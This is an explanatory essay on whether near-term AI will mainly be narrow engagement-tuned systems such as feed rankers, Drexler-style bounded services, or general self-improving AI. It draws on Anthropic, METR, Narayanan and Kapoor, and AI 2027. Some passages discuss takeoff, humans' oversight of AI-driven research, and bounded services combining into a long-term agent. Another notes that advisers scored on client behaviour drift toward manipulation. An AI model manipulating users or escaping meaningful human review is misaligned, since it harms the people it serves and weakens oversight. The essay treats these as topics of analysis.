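# Narrow AI tuned on simple feedback, or general and self-improving AI: which is the realistic near-term form?

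## What the disagreement is about

People who forecast the near future of artificial intelligence (AI) often have different machines in mind. One is a program that its owner has trained to write social media posts that get as many reshares as possible. Another is a program that does part of the research for its own successor by writing code and running experiments at engineers' request.

Versions of both exist. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tuned language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce text, to win over audiences in simulated sales, elections and social media. In the social media setting, engagement (users clicking, liking, commenting, resharing or staying longer) rose by 7.5%. On the self-improving side, Anthropic's language model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its own codebase as of May 2026, by the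 company's own count in *When AI builds itself*.

"Near-term AI" can mean either kind of system, and people who use the phrase don't always say which they mean. Someone who pictures a narrow AI that writes posts will ask about feeds, advertising and disinformation, while someone who pictures a general AI that does research will ask how soon the next model will arrive and who will check it. The two are harder to tell apart because they can start as the same model and differ only in what their developers did with it afterwards.

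### How a model learns from text, and then from a score

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, called pre-training, the model processes a huge collection of books, web pages and source code, and at each point scores every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next scores a little higher next time. The model picks up whatever patterns help with prediction, including rules of grammar and facts of chemistry that nobody typed in.

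A model fresh from this stage is good at continuing text, which is some way short of reliably answering a question or fixing a bug. So developers train it further for a particular purpose, which is called fine-tuning, and much of this further training relies on a feedback signal: a measured outcome such as a click, a reshare, a rating or a passed test. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which outputs that score well become more likely. It runs roughly like this:

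1. The model gets a prompt, say "write a post about the new bus timetable", and produces several candidate posts.
2. Each post gets a score.
3. Training adjusts the weights so that posts like the high scorers become more probable and posts like the low scorers less so.
4. The cycle repeats over many prompts.

Tuning on feedback raises the average of r(x, y), the score that output y gets on prompt x. Clicks from real users are slow to collect, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the feedback an output would get, and use its predictions as the scores. In mathematics and programming, they can instead use verifiable rewards, which come from automatically checking whether an answer is correct or code passes its tests.

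This stage matters more than it used to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, found that since January 2025 capability gains had come increasingly from training after the first stage and from extra computing power during use, rather than from larger models alone.

The score is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the developer wants. The post-writer is scored on clicks instead of satisfaction. Tests are a proxy for good software, and code can pass all of them and still be hard for the next engineer to work on. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes the same problem in fiction, where repeated testing and revision can leave each passage of a story well written but the whole uncompelling. Anthropic also uses a proxy when it measures its own progress. Its engineers merged eight times as much code per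 day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

### Three things that "narrow" can mean

"Narrow" can describe an AI system's objective, competence, or deployment. A system with a narrow objective has a single number to increase. One with narrow competence can do little beyond one task or a small family of tasks. One with narrow deployment appears in only one product, whatever else it could do. People arguing about near-term AI often switch between these meanings, but a system can easily be narrow in one sense and general in another.

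The ranking algorithm behind a social media feed is narrow in its goal, its abilities and its deployment. It raises engagement, can only order posts, and runs inside one app. If an airline uses a language model in a help window for discussing bookings, the deployment is also narrow, but the same model could summarise a contract or write a computer program if the airline let it.

Anthropic runs a test that separates objective from competence just as clearly. Each time it releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The objective is to raise a single number, chosen in advance, but the model is the same Claude that people use for correspondence and legal questions. The reshare-tuned post-writer falls somewhere between these examples. Its objective and use are both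 narrow, but it began as a general language model, and how much of that breadth survives the tuning would have to be determined by experiment.

A general system handles many kinds of task, including ones it was not specifically trained for, but researchers disagree about borderline cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats self-driving cars as narrow systems and excludes them from its scope. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to predict how proteins interact or to design new molecules. Many people would call that narrow. A general system can also be bad at some tasks. The same report describes current abilities as "jagged" because leading systems can answer expert-level science questions but still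 miscount the objects in a picture.

Self-improvement may not need generality, though the label "general and self-improving" pairs them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that to speed up AI research, AI has to be good at finding better algorithms. It could become very good at that, and at other work that is easy to check, without becoming much better at the rest of what the economy needs. Progress inside the laboratories could then accelerate with little effect on most workplaces. The paper calls its clean division between the two kinds of ability a strong simplification, and allows that gains could spill over in time. Still, because the two could develop separately, evidence of faster AI research is not automatically evidence of general competence.

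### Help with research, and a closed loop

In recursive self-improvement, AI improves AI, and the improved system is better at making the next improvement. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine far cleverer than any person could design still cleverer machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later gave the process its current name. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), his version required the system to get better at improving itself, not only at its tasks.

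The word "self" in "self-improving" is misleading because it suggests one program rewriting its own code. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes that case, but also an AI system that builds an entirely new one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) goes further and allows the improvement loop to run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers. A common objection, made in Interrupted Thoughts' newsletter essay *Dumb Skynet* (2025), is that language models are static once deployed, since they learn nothing lasting from the millions of conversations they hold. That is a fair reason to doubt that a chatbot will get smarter by chatting, but it has much less force against a model that helps engineers train the next model, because the improvement goes into the successor.

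Even so, the term covers too much. Cunningham and colleagues complain that writers use it in several inconsistent ways, and they separate four ideas that it tends to swallow:

- A feedback loop exists when a technology's output helps to produce the next version of it. Most technologies have one.
- AI research is automatable when AI can make improvements on its own that are at least as good as those of human researchers, at equal cost. People might go on doing the work anyway, because of regulation or slow adoption.
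- Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI is enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and computer chips.
- An intelligence explosion, in the strict mathematical sense, has capabilities going to infinity in finite time.

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Suppose it rises by 1% while staff and chips stay the same. If the speed at which researchers find further improvements then rises by more than 1%, growth in efficiency keeps accelerating on its own. At exactly 1%, growth continues at a steady exponential rate, and below 1% it gradually dies out. This figure is the sum of two effects. The direct effect is that past discoveries make new ones easier or, more often, harder. The indirect effect is that better algorithms make more capable models, which find algorithms faster. Progress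 can therefore slow down even when an AI does all its own research, if good ideas become scarce quickly enough, and it can in principle speed up when people do the research.

Whether an AI research system's progress leads to further progress is a separate question from whether it still needs people. Anthropic reserves the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and it wrote in 2026 that "we are not there yet". It describes its own history as a progression from chatbots that supplied snippets of code for people to paste in, to agents that edited whole files, and then to agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. People still choose the goals and decide which results to trust.

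METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) broadly supports this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR also found that human researchers were still in control and that much of the speed-up came from their use of models as research assistants. Outsiders cannot fully verify these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In a post included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that, according to METR's conclusions, AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

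That is large-scale assistance rather than a closed loop that needs no human. Much of the forecasting is about how far apart the two are. That distance also bears on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) holds that such recursive improvement could make the transition "explosive", particularly if systems can improve a wide range of their own abilities with full autonomy. In other forecasts, takeoff lasts years or decades, or never happens.

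### The three views

According to the narrow-optimiser view, near-term AI will mostly be the feed rankers, ad writers and text generators already in use, which each raise one number, usually some form of engagement. *Dumb Skynet* makes this case for feed algorithms, which it calls "dumb" because they optimise one thing, and it treats talk of superintelligence as a distraction from the harm they do. The essay distinguishes feed algorithms from language models, so applying its argument to text generators tuned on reshares extends it.

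On the services view, AI arrives as many bounded systems that each perform a task, which the engineer K. Eric Drexler calls AI services. They may be very capable, but on this view they spread at about the pace of earlier technologies because firms, regulators and habits change slowly. People continue to decide how much power to give them.

The self-improvement view is that general systems will arrive soon and do more and more of the work of building their successors. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz of the newsletter thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

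The camps overlap more than this suggests. *Dumb Skynet* recommends *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay on the services side, as the best general answer to fears of superintelligence. In the first of the three futures that Anthropic sketches, progress stalls and today's abilities spread through the economy, though the company thinks this unlikely.

### What "near-term" can mean

Some of the disagreement is about timing and adoption rather than the technology itself. "Near-term AI" may mean the AI most people use, the AI that earns the most money, or the AI that becomes technically possible within a few years.

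If the realistic near-term form is judged by how widely it is used, both narrow and general AI qualify. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI for work and learning when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* was published. Feeds, which run on narrow AI, also reach a very large number of people. *Dumb Skynet* claims that they decide most of the news most people see, but it gives no figure.

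Income is a poor guide to an AI system's capability. A ranking system that gets slightly more people to click on advertisements can be worth a fortune without being able to do anything else. Investment is also a poor guide to income, because the hundreds of billions of dollars that AI developers have announced for data centres are a bet on what future systems will earn.

The hardest question to settle is what AI will be able to do in a few years. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, progress to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic expects that, if current trends hold, AI in 2027 could handle tasks that take a skilled person weeks.

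A person can consistently believe that feed rankers will affect more people in 2027 than any other kind of AI and that a laboratory will have automated most of its research by then. That automation could be well under way before the public has any contact with it. According to the Indian Express, the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic came from unreleased internal models, so some of the most capable systems of October 2026 had no public users.

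## The view that narrow systems tuned on engagement are the near-term reality

Feed-ranking systems select what billions of people see in their feeds every day, while some of the most capable AI systems of 2026 run only inside laboratories. On the narrow-optimiser view, people should therefore study feeds to learn how AI is affecting society.

Modestino, who writes the newsletter Interrupted Thoughts, put the case in *Dumb Skynet* in December 2025. The title borrows the name of the hostile military AI in the *Terminator* films. Modestino's point is that a destructive machine is already running and happens to be stupid. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

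1. Programs that optimise engagement already run the big social media feeds.
2. They need no scientific breakthrough, only data about users and endless testing of what holds their attention.
3. They pay, because platforms sell that attention to advertisers.
4. They reach billions of people.
5. They do harm without being intelligent in any rich sense. A program that learns only what keeps people looking can still push politicians, publishers and ordinary users towards outrage.
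6. Talk of a superintelligent takeover therefore distracts from damage that is already happening, and flatters the companies that cause it.

Modestino sees nothing alarming in a machine that outperforms people at a task, since calculators already do and automation is meant to. A feed ranker can likewise hold attention better than any human editor without understanding what a post means.

The complaint that worrying about superintelligence distracts from present harms is older than chatbots. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski attacked the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for an intelligence explosion in a talk in Zagreb, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He imagined the atomic scientists of 1945 worrying so much about setting the atmosphere on fire that they forgot they were also making nuclear weapons. He thought the pressing questions about machine learning were how people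 use it to exploit others and how careless builders put immoral behaviour into automated systems. He had surveillance in mind more than feeds. The talk still has admirers, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (June 2026) brought it to new readers.

### How a feed ranker works

Feed rankers are simpler than their reputation suggests. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains the usual design in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a guide from 2023. When someone opens an app, roughly this happens:

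1. A fast, crude filter cuts the available posts to a few hundred candidates.
2. For each candidate, a trained model predicts the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, reshare it and so on. It does so by finding patterns in how similar users responded to similar posts.
3. The ranker multiplies each probability by a weight, which engineers have chosen, and adds up the results.
4. It sorts the posts by score and makes some adjustments, for example so that one prolific friend doesn't fill the whole feed.

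In symbols, a post's score for a given user is

score = a × (w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ)

where P₁ is the predicted probability of the first kind of action, w₁ is the weight on that action, and a is an optional multiplier, such as one for how close the user is to the person posting. Whatever the user then does, including scrolling past, goes into the records from which the model learns.

Engagement rankers are not very good at predicting what an individual user will do. On most platforms, the chance that a user engages with a recommended post is below 1%, and even on TikTok it is a little over 5%. Narayanan attributes this to the difficulty of predicting individuals, and says the rankers are accurate in the aggregate. Facebook (2021) said it scores an average of more than 1,000 posts per user per day for more than 2 billion people, which comes to over two trillion scores a day.

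None of this needed a breakthrough. Amazon was recommending products from purchase records in the late 1990s, and social platforms adopted the approach in the 2010s. In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula. It used the same multiply-and-add procedure, as Narayanan described in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Twitter's successor, X, still uses this procedure. Its ranker predicts fifteen kinds of action, according to code documentation updated in May (X, 2026). Likes and reposts add to the score, while blocks, mutes and reports subtract from it.

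X's For You feed uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, which complicates Modestino's sharp division between "dumb" feed algorithms and the neural networks behind chatbots. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported, when X first released the feed's code in January, that X had adapted the transformer from xAI's language model Grok-1. X's ranker is narrow because its engineers trained it to predict the probabilities of clicks, replies and so on from a user's history and a set of posts. The same type of network, trained on text, can hold a conversation, so research on general systems can also improve narrow feed algorithms.

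### Two posts under Facebook's 2018 weights

Facebook learned how much the weights matter when it changed them. Likes, comments and reshares fell through 2017. In January 2018 the company announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. According to internal documents cited by Hagey and Horwitz (2021) in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, the company also made the change because staff feared that users who interacted less would eventually leave.

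The team had little more than a month to set the points. According to Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries and studied experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments. It settled on 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. Many people surveyed placed little value on having their posts reshared, but reshares still scored well above likes.

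A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens. If each word is one token, "so sorry for your loss" and "what a disgrace you are" would both have earned 30 points.

Suppose the ranker has to order two posts from friends, a photo of a dog and a link to an infuriating article about a politician. The probabilities below are invented, but all are under 1%, as engagement rates usually are. The table multiplies them by 10,000 to avoid long decimals, so 70 likes means a 0.7% chance of a like.

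| Action | Weight | Dog photo: expected actions | Points | Angry article: expected actions | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 70 | 70 | 20 | 20 |
| Reaction emoji | 5 | 6 | 30 | 6 | 30 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 30 |
| Significant reshare | 30 | 1 | 30 | 4 | 120 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1 | 30 | 4 | 120 |
| Total | | 80 | 170 | 40 | 320 |

The article draws half as many interactions as the photo and gets nearly twice the score, so it goes higher in the feed.

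Facebook also multiplied the total by a closeness figure, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. If the friend's multiplier is 1 and the article comes from a stranger, the article's score drops to 96 and the dog post ranks higher. The formula favoured friends, but this didn't help when a friend had shared the angry article.

In 2020 Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5. If the other weights in the example stay the same, the photo now scores 134.5 and the article 185, so the article still ranks higher because comments count for so much. In his Knight First Amendment Institute guide, Narayanan suspects that something like this happened on the real platform, since divisive posts reliably attract comments, but he admits that nobody outside the company can be sure.

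Staff also changed how much emoji reactions counted. They had already lowered "angry" to 1.5 points, and in 2020 they decided to make it worth nothing. Metz quotes an internal document showing that they had asked the communications team whether zero or half a point would be easier to defend in public. "Optimising one number" fairly describes what the ranker does, but people decide what goes into the number. Modestino would agree, having insisted in the essay that people build these systems and choose how much power to give them.

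One objection to calling this a machine problem is that people write the posts, and newspapers chased outrage long before feeds existed. Modestino grants this but argues that scale makes the difference, because a feed rewards millions of people at once for whatever gets attention, and they learn from the reward. The Facebook documents contain some evidence for this. Hagey and Horwitz reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the 2018 change. Facebook's own data scientists also warned that publishers were turning to sensationalism.

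This is decent evidence that the weights changed what people chose to post, but weaker evidence about the effect on readers. The Polish figure is the party's own estimate, and a party has reason to blame the platform for its own conduct. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before the platform existed. Measuring how a feed affects its readers requires controlled experiments.

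### Who uses feeds, and who pays for them

Narayanan wrote in *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?* (AI as Normal Technology) that recommendation algorithms were probably the type of AI that most shaped people's experience online. Chatbots have since come to rival them.

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, averaged 3.64 billion daily users in September 2026 (Meta, 2026). That same month, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT. Because some weekly users don't come back every day, the gap in daily use is probably wider than three to one. But Meta's total includes WhatsApp and Messenger (Associated Press, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026), and people who only send messages may never scroll through a ranked feed. Feeds very likely still have more users, but general assistants can't be dismissed as speculation when one already has more than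 a billion weekly users.

The financial case for feeds is stronger. Platforms tune them for longer sessions and more return visits, which represent attention they can sell, as another Knight First Amendment Institute essay explains. Meta took in $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier. Almost all of that came from advertising, according to ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). The company took in $86 billion in all of 2020.

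Meta's daily users grew by only 3% over the year, but it showed 10% more advertisements and charged 14% more for each. Those two increases account for nearly all the growth in revenue. Susan Li, the company's finance chief, credits its AI investments with more engagement, better recommendations and substantial extra advertising income. She was speaking to investors, who welcome such claims, but the rise in advertising income is consistent with her account.

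In August 2026 Meta agreed with 52 attorneys general to pay up to about $18.59 billion to settle litigation over social media and teenagers' mental health. The settlement doesn't establish that the feeds caused the harm, but it does show that a company can face very large claims over products that aren't superintelligent. Meta can afford the settlement. The $9.89 billion it charged to the third quarter was less than half of what its operating profit would have been without the charge.

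But Meta's capital spending, which includes AI infrastructure, came to $34.9 billion in the same quarter and left the company with slightly negative free cash flow. Meta expects to spend $135–145 billion for the year. It has launched what it calls its first frontier model, and more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada have set up accounts for Muse, its AI agent. Meta has the most lucrative engagement-tuned system in the accounts above, yet it is using the income from feeds to build general systems, so it doesn't expect engagement tuning to be the whole of near-term AI. Meta could be wrong to do this, but the fact that narrow systems are profitable clearly doesn't imply that companies will stop at them.

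### Is takeoff a distraction?

Everything so far supports the view that feeds deserve attention now. It says very little about whether a takeoff is coming.

Modestino argues for the last step partly from motive. If the machine is what is capable of evil, the companies controlling it look like a restraint on it, and their leaders can talk about extinction instead of answering for what their products already do. That may be so, but a warning that is convenient for the person giving it can still be true. Modestino also concedes that AI safety research is the first time technology companies have really worked to understand and publicise the risks of their products, which is more than they did for engagement-tuned feeds.

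Cegłowski's bomb analogy has a similar weakness. By his own account, the physicists checked whether a test could ignite the atmosphere, and they could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. They still went on to build the bomb. One could as easily conclude that someone should do a similar calculation for AI.

He also gave reasons to think that takeoff won't happen, and these bear more directly on the forecast. Brains are too interconnected for a person to find the part that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat the procedure until they are the best surgeon who ever lived. He thought trained AI systems were much the same. He observed that practical AI had succeeded by training relatively simple networks on huge amounts of data, and that there was nowhere to make clever improvements in a trained network, "short of retraining on even more data".

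Cegłowski described the AI of 2016 well, and he gave a fair warning against imagining a program that rewrites itself over a weekend. But the same method, training simple networks on a great deal of data, later produced language models that write software and answer legal questions. He was right about the method but wrong to infer from it that general systems were far away. His exception for retraining also turned out to matter, because laboratories do retrain their models, now with AI's help. In 2016 he could fairly call AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment", but by October 2026 METR was measuring how much faster Anthropic's models were improving.

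### Can a model that doesn't learn from use become general?

Modestino argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) isn't coming, largely because deployed language models don't learn from use. Companies train a model on one set of processors, then copy it to another set, where people use it. Training the copies continuously would take far more energy and computing power than anyone could justify. Human intelligence depends on plasticity, the ability to keep learning from the world. Without it, Modestino concludes in Interrupted Thoughts, "there is simply no road to AGI".

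The description is broadly accurate, but it may not support the conclusion, which conflates the ability to do many kinds of task with the ability to learn something lasting from each one.

A system can be general even if its weights are fixed. A language model's weights don't change when a user pastes in the manual for an unfamiliar machine, but the model can use the manual to answer questions for the rest of the conversation. It is somewhat like a doctor who can't form new memories but still knows medicine, and can read the notes on a new patient and suggest a diagnosis.

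The code that X released runs from saved copies of trained models, and its ranker takes the user's recent engagement as an input. The ranker can respond to someone's new interest in gardening without any change to its weights, because the gardening posts are now part of that input. Feeds and chatbots both adapt to their current input in this way, and both need further training for the change to last.

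Language models also get that further training, between one release and the next. Developers can collect conversations, ratings and records of failed tasks, and train the successor on them, so a family of models can learn from use even when no single model does. One training run serves every copy, which avoids the cost Modestino objects to, that of paying for millions of separate copies to learn continuously. But the delay is long compared with a person's learning, and private conversations may never reach the training set.

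The objection is partly right. Much of an experienced employee's value comes from things learned on the job, such as which customer always pays late and which test fails for no good reason. A model that forgets these has to work from written records, and Modestino complains that models lose track of information even within one long conversation. If better records and longer inputs don't solve this, general systems could remain poor replacements for long-serving employees, which would slow the systems' spread through the economy. Forgetting would hinder AI research less, because code, experimental results and failed attempts are already in files that a model can read.

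### What the view predicts

The loosest form of this view is almost impossible to refute, because feeds will still exist in 2030 and some people will still object to them. The view can be tested if its supporters commit to a stronger claim.

People who hold this view should expect feeds to stay ahead of general assistants in daily users and hours spent. If people moved much of their scrolling time to assistants, that would be evidence against the view. If a developer tuned an assistant to keep people chatting, that would partly support the view, because the assistant's objective would be narrow even though its abilities weren't.

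Company accounts offer a test of the claim about money. The claim is right if Meta's general models make money mainly by improving recommendations and selling more advertisements, and wrong if customers pay enough for general systems to cover the cost of building them.

The argument about fixed weights implies that models that learn only between releases should keep failing at long, unfamiliar jobs, and that successors trained partly on records of use shouldn't do much better. Steady progress on such jobs without continuous learning would refute the argument. So would a sustained acceleration of AI research with no growth in staff or chips, which is also hard to reconcile with the claim that takeoff is only a story.

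The claim about harm is the easiest to test, at least for the platforms. They can lower the weights on comments and reshares for some randomly chosen users and keep the weights unchanged for others. Less hostility and distress in the first group would support Modestino. If the groups did not differ, the feeds would seem much less likely to be the main cause, although the test would miss harm that reaches both groups through politicians and publishers.

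## The view that AI arrives as many services and spreads like other technologies

AI products with limited jobs can still be intelligent. Like Modestino, Drexler doubts the usual story about a single machine mind, but he expects a large enough collection of bounded services to match anything such a mind could do. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes how the collection might grow and why it could speed up its own growth.

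### Drexler's services

Drexler begins with what engineers build and what customers ask for, whereas earlier writers usually pictured advanced AI as a single rational agent pursuing its own goals. A system that translates contracts, for example, needs broad knowledge to do the job well. It has to recognise that "party" can mean someone bound by the contract, but it doesn't need long-term plans. It takes in one text, uses a limited amount of computing power and returns another. Drexler gives translation as an example of a service that could become superhuman while staying safe.

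Drexler calls the whole collection comprehensive AI services. It covers more and more tasks because one of the services is developing new ones. If a hospital needs to schedule its operating theatres and nothing suitable exists, a development service builds a scheduler, tests it and hands it over. The collection is general because it can build whatever people ask for, so each product can stay limited. Some products may be agents, such as a robot that finds its way around a warehouse, but he doesn't think progress depends on them.

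AI research also consists of tasks, so services can take it over piece by piece:

1. Engineers automate parts of the research. One tool proposes network designs, another writes code and another looks for errors.
2. These tools make it faster to build better tools, including their own replacements.
3. People do a shrinking share of the work, which approaches zero without having to reach it.

Drexler calls this "asymptotically recursive improvement" and considers it the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. He therefore disagrees with the narrow-optimiser view that takeoff is mainly a distraction from feeds. He also thinks people can guide and monitor the process without slowing it much, because they can work outside the main research loop.

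Much of this resembles AI development in 2026. At Anthropic, people set the goals while AI agents write most of the code, which is closer to the research process Drexler described than to a program rewriting itself. Drexler also distinguished competence from learning, and Modestino's argument about fixed weights blurs that distinction.

Feeds are among the dangers in this view too. Drexler warned of "seductive and addictive applications", and of advisers that manipulate their clients. If a developer scores an adviser on what its clients do, training favours manipulation. The developer could instead score the advice on how well it would turn out if someone followed it, but Drexler conceded that competition may still favour messages with a perverse appeal. An AI that writes posts and is tuned on reshares is a good example of this problem.

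### Would the services stay separate?

Drexler saw no compelling value in general agents, since services could deliver whatever an agent delivered. Some readers doubted this. If a small charity's treasurer resigns the week before an audit, somebody has to find the accounts, work out what the auditor will ask for and decide which bills can wait. Services could do each part, but whoever divides up the work has to understand the whole situation. Customers would pay well for a system that could do this too, and a developer who sold one would have built something close to a general agent.

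Bounded services could also combine into a system that behaves much like a single agent with a long-term goal. This might happen if an overseer service takes a goal, splits it into tasks for other services, and runs for months choosing those tasks itself, while its developer trains it on the final outcome. Drexler replies that a system made of many agents doesn't automatically pursue one goal, and that even high-level design work breaks down into parts that aren't agents. But he admits that preventing agent-like behaviour from emerging needs further study.

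Developers therefore face a trade-off. Weak services are easy to check but need a lot of coordination, so they may lose out to a unified system. Stronger services need less coordination, but each one is harder to check. Drexler expects people to keep strategic decisions for themselves, because competition gives them little incentive to hand these over. That is plausible for an annual budget, but less so where advice arrives faster than anyone can review it, because people who approve advice without reviewing it are only formally in charge.

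This means that developers have to keep choosing to limit what a service does, sometimes when customers would pay them to remove the limits. It doesn't prove that general agents will prevail.

### One general model behind many services

Drexler published his report in early 2019, shortly before OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2, and did not foresee what became the standard way of making AI services. Developers now train a large general model, called a foundation model, once on broad data, then adapt it to many tasks by fine-tuning it or just giving it instructions.

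The reason is mostly cost. Suppose developers want to automate n tasks. Building each system from scratch costs C, training a foundation model costs F, and adapting it to one task costs a. The totals are

separate systems: n × C

one shared model: F + n × a

Suppose, as an invented example, that C is $10 million, F is $1 billion and a is $100,000. Ten tasks would cost $100 million with separate systems and just over $1 billion with a shared model. A thousand tasks would cost $10 billion with separate systems and $1.1 billion with a shared model. The shared model becomes cheaper at just over a hundred tasks.

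Whether services share a model affects how automation spreads as well as what it costs. With separate systems, firms would automate one task after another, starting with the most profitable. With a shared model, little happens until the model is good enough, and then many tasks become cheap to automate at about the same time. Models become more general by degrees, so the change needn't be sudden, but there is less reason to expect slow, task-by-task automation. The industry also becomes more concentrated, because far fewer firms can spend $1 billion than $100,000. A flaw in the shared model can also appear in every service built on it.

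Drexler was right to expect many AI products instead of one machine. He also saw that a system could have broad knowledge and a narrow job, as with translation systems that learn from open-ended collections of text. But he was wrong that developers would do best to build broad abilities out of focused ones, since the makers of language models mostly built the broad system first. Specialising is still worthwhile in some cases, because a smaller model tuned for one job costs less to run.

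His safety argument is weakened more. A theatre scheduler built from scratch can't write malicious software, because it can only schedule. A scheduler made from a language model is, like the airline's help window, narrow only in how it is deployed. It may well be able to write malicious software, and only its instructions, permissions and further training would prevent it.

### Why useful methods can take decades to matter

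Cheap services could in principle spread quickly, so the forecast of slow change needs its own argument. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made one in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. Such technologies can transform a society, but they take decades to do it, and people remain in control. Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff and consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They present their forecast as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

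Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the path from laboratory to society into stages:

| Stage | What happens | Narayanan's example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find new methods, which bring new capabilities | Language models |
| Innovation | Companies turn the capabilities into products | An AI code editor |
| Early adoption | People start using the products | Individuals making simple apps with AI |
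| Adaptation | People and organisations change how they do things | Extreme personalisation |

Turning a capability into a product is slow because products have to be reliable. If a model reads invoices correctly 99% of the time, a firm with 10,000 invoices a month gets about 100 wrong. Because it doesn't know which ones, it may have to keep paying people to check them all. Narayanan points out that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful.

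Early adoption is slow because people have to learn new skills and change their habits. The technology publisher O'Reilly gives the example of ChatGPT's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Before GPT-5, less than 1% of free users and less than 7% of paying users used them on a given day, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. That obstacle was fairly easy to remove, since a company can make the better model the default. Adaptation requires larger changes. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic model still has to rearrange its clinics, satisfy its regulator and settle who is liable when the model is wrong.

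Narayanan told O'Reilly that he wouldn't expect recursive self-improvement, if it happened, to be an exception to these patterns. To see why he could be right, suppose a new capability takes two years to invent, three to turn into products and fifteen to spread through the economy. If AI makes invention ten times faster and changes nothing else, the total falls from 20 years to 18.2, or 9%.

But a delay alone would not keep change gradual. If every invention took eighteen years to reach the economy, and inventions started arriving ten times as fast, the economy would eventually change faster too. Change would stay gradual only if organisations could absorb a limited amount of it each year. Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on workflows and institutions suggests that they mean this kind of limit, which is the stronger version of their case.

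Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later insisted, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They also warned that readers who had moved towards their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might not have understood it. This warning is fair, because a thesis about how slowly society changes doesn't depend on how good or bad any one model is.

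Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, also objects to calling AI normal, but for a different reason. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) rejects the label entirely and treats it as rhetoric. Narayanan and Kapoor are open to this criticism because they use "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription at once. A teacher, for example, could agree that AI will spread slowly and still refuse to treat it as an ordinary classroom tool.

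### The quarrel with the authors of AI 2027

The best-known opposing forecast is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others also published in April 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the same team, predicts that AI will enter a recursive self-improvement loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will be so capable that any calculation of what AI "can't possibly do" will be moot.

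This is a strong criticism because the obstacles in the table would take less time to overcome if AI could work on them too. An AI that could design products, retrain staff and fill in the regulator's forms would shorten the later stages as well as invention. In the hypothetical example, if it halved both later stages, the total would fall from 20 years to 9.2. But the criticism depends on such an AI arriving soon, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. The AI Futures team more or less accepts that dependence when it calls its whole body of forecasts the strongest response it can offer.

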